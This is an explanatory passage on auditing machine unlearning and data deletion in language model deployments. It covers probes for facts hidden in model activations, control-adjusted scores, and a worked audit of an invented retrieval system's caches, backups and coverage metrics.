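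A model can carry a fact through most of its layers and drop it at the last step. Let r be the model's internal state just before it chooses a token, and let z = Wr + b be the resulting scores for all tokens. Suppose there is a direction v for which Wv = λ1, where 1 is a vector of ones. Moving r by any amount t along v then adds the same number to every score, and

softmax(z + tλ1) = softmax(z),

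so the probabilities stay the same. Information stored along v is in the model but has no effect on its next token. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues prove a more general version of this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026, not the 2025 paper of the same name with the Mount Fuji example).

An unlearned model can therefore still hold a fact that it no longer states. To find out whether this happens, the researchers trained a small decoder on the activations at each layer, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. When asked in which year a television presenter had hosted Elton John's stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder gave the correct year, 2005, from layer 28, three layers before the end. RMU, another unlearning method, had passed tests with older probes, which only chose among a few options, but it leaked badly under free-form decoding.

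A probe also needs a control, because it is trained on labelled examples and can learn the answer itself. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of image classification, a simple probe recognised pictures of the forgotten class 98.2% of the time in the original network and 45.1% of the time in a network retrained without that class. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Without the retrained network for comparison, an auditor who found 45% in an unlearned network would wrongly conclude that the network still retained knowledge of the class.

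Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, built the control into the score. They audited 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU authors. For questions where a model didn't name the author, they translated its middle layers into words and counted how often part of the name was among the top ten. With A as that rate, the score is

J = (A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference),

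which is 0 at the level of a model that never saw the authors and 1 at the level before unlearning. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models were above the reference. Methods differed widely: the median for NPO was 0.00.

The score also predicted recovery, with higher-scoring models needing fewer training steps to regain the facts (rank correlation −0.70). For individual facts, its predictions were close to chance. An operator could therefore use the audit to identify a model that is likely to regain facts, but not to predict whether Eastmere will come back.

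Song and colleagues then trained models to score low on the audit. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had hidden the facts from the audit. Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained against their own decoders, but checked the result with a different attack. After retraining, their model recalled 19% less of the forgotten news content than the best earlier defence they tested. An operator who uses a probe during unlearning should also judge the result with a different test.

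### A worked audit

Suppose the company runs an open model on rented servers. The operator has deleted the staff file, the colleague's memo and Vale's biographical note, along with every derived copy on the list. The model's weights are unchanged, and the documents about the minibus and the flowers are still in the store. For comparison, the operator builds a second store by indexing the surviving documents from scratch, and connects it to the same model with empty caches.

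The audit puts both systems through the same steps, using a separate copy for each test that changes anything:

1. **Inspect the store** before asking any questions, because answers can create new copies. Search the documents, chunks and summaries for the target in any wording.
2. **Ask with retrieval on**, bypassing the caches. Use 100 questions for each target.
3. **Ask with retrieval off.** The contrast with step 2 separates the store from the weights, as in Raeesi and Roed's audit.
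4. **Warm the caches.** Turn them on, ask every question once, then ask again in different words and score the second round.
5. **Rebuild the index** with the ordinary weekly run and repeat the questions.
6. **Restore a backup** on an isolated machine, apply the list of deleted record numbers and repeat the questions.
7. **Retest later**, here after 30 days of normal use.

The results below are invented. Each cell gives the audited system's result first and the reference's second. The first row shows how many records state the target, and the other rows show how many of 100 replies state it.

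| Route | ADDRESS, day 0 | ADDRESS, day 30 | BIRTHPLACE, day 0 | BIRTHPLACE, day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store contents | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Retrieval on, caches bypassed | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 92 / 92 | 93 / 92 |
| Retrieval off | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 91 | 91 / 91 |
| Warm caches | 3 / 3 | 22 / 3 | 92 / 92 | 92 / 92 |
| Rebuilt index | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 92 / 92 | 93 / 92 |
| Restored backup | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 92 / 92 | 92 / 92 |
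| Logs at an outside monitoring firm | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Disks at the hosting company | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

**ADDRESS, 3 / 3.** The two systems work out the address equally often from the minibus timetable and email, which is a failure of secrecy but not of forgetting.

**ADDRESS, 22 / 3 with warm caches.** The answers are clean when the software bypasses the caches, so the source must be a saved answer. That answer wasn't in the caches on day 0. Most likely, a server was offline when the operator emptied the caches and has since rejoined with its old copy.

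With retrieval off, the system under test and the reference system each give 91 correct answers about the birthplace, which come from the model's weights. The scores match because the two systems share a model, so the match doesn't show whether the model has forgotten the fact. This reference leaves the fact out of the store only. If the request also covers the model, the operator needs a reference model that never learned the birthplace. Even without one, the operator can tell that 91 correct answers are far too many to be guesses.

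In the BIRTHPLACE case, the store has one new record on day 30, an uploaded press kit that names Eastmere. Asking the test questions barely reveals it, because the model already names the town nearly every time. When a fact is in the model's weights, only inspecting the store can reliably find a copy there. Whether the press kit counts as a failure depends on the removal request's rules for when a fact may legitimately return.

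If the operator had already made the model unlearn the birthplace, the press kit's effect would have been clear, because the model would have given few correct answers with retrieval off and many with it on. The operator would then also retrain and quantise copies of the model, as described above.

Small differences in such a table mean little. With 100 questions per system and a true rate of 3% for both systems, their measured rates can easily differ by nearly 5 percentage points by chance. Detecting a real gap of that size takes more questions.

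### Two coverage scores

Xu and colleagues propose two numbers for summarising an audit like this. Give each route p a weight w_p. Let z_p be 1 if the operator completed the tests on that route and 0 otherwise, and let b_p be 1 if the route passed at every agreed time and kind of access. Then

test coverage = Σ w_p z_p / Σ w_p,

pass coverage = Σ w_p z_p b_p / Σ w_p.

For the ADDRESS, a route passes if the audited system has no extra records and gives at most five more revealing replies per 100 than the reference. The operator tested six of the eight equally weighted routes, so test coverage is 6/8 = 0.75. Five of them passed, so pass coverage is 5/8 = 0.625. The cache counts as a failure even though it passed on day 0.

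For the birthplace, test coverage is also 0.75. If the request covers the model and doesn't allow the press kit, every tested route fails, so pass coverage is 0.

The scores aren't probabilities. A pass coverage of 0.625 doesn't mean a 62.5% chance that the address is gone, since the cache reveals it now. The scores also depend on how the operator divides up the routes. Splitting "retrieval off" into five routes, one per language, would make 12 routes for the address, with 10 tested and nine passed if the model doesn't give the address in any of the languages. The share tested would rise to 0.83 and pass coverage to 0.75 with no change to the system. With the original routes, giving the cache three times the weight of any other route would change the scores to 0.8 and 0.5.

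Neither score can show that the list of routes is complete, because an unlisted route counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Suppose the software also copies all answers nightly to an analytics database that the operator doesn't know about. The scores stay at 0.75 and 0.625. Once someone finds the database and adds it as an untested route, the scores fall to 0.67 and 0.56, although the system hasn't changed. Both scores could be 1.0 while the address was still in that database.

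An operator can check the list by planting an invented record, much as Lei and colleagues planted canaries in chat histories. After a few weeks of normal use, the operator searches every disk, log and cache for it. If the record turns up somewhere that isn't on the list, the list is missing a route. The search can still miss reworded copies, and it can't reach the outside firms' machines.
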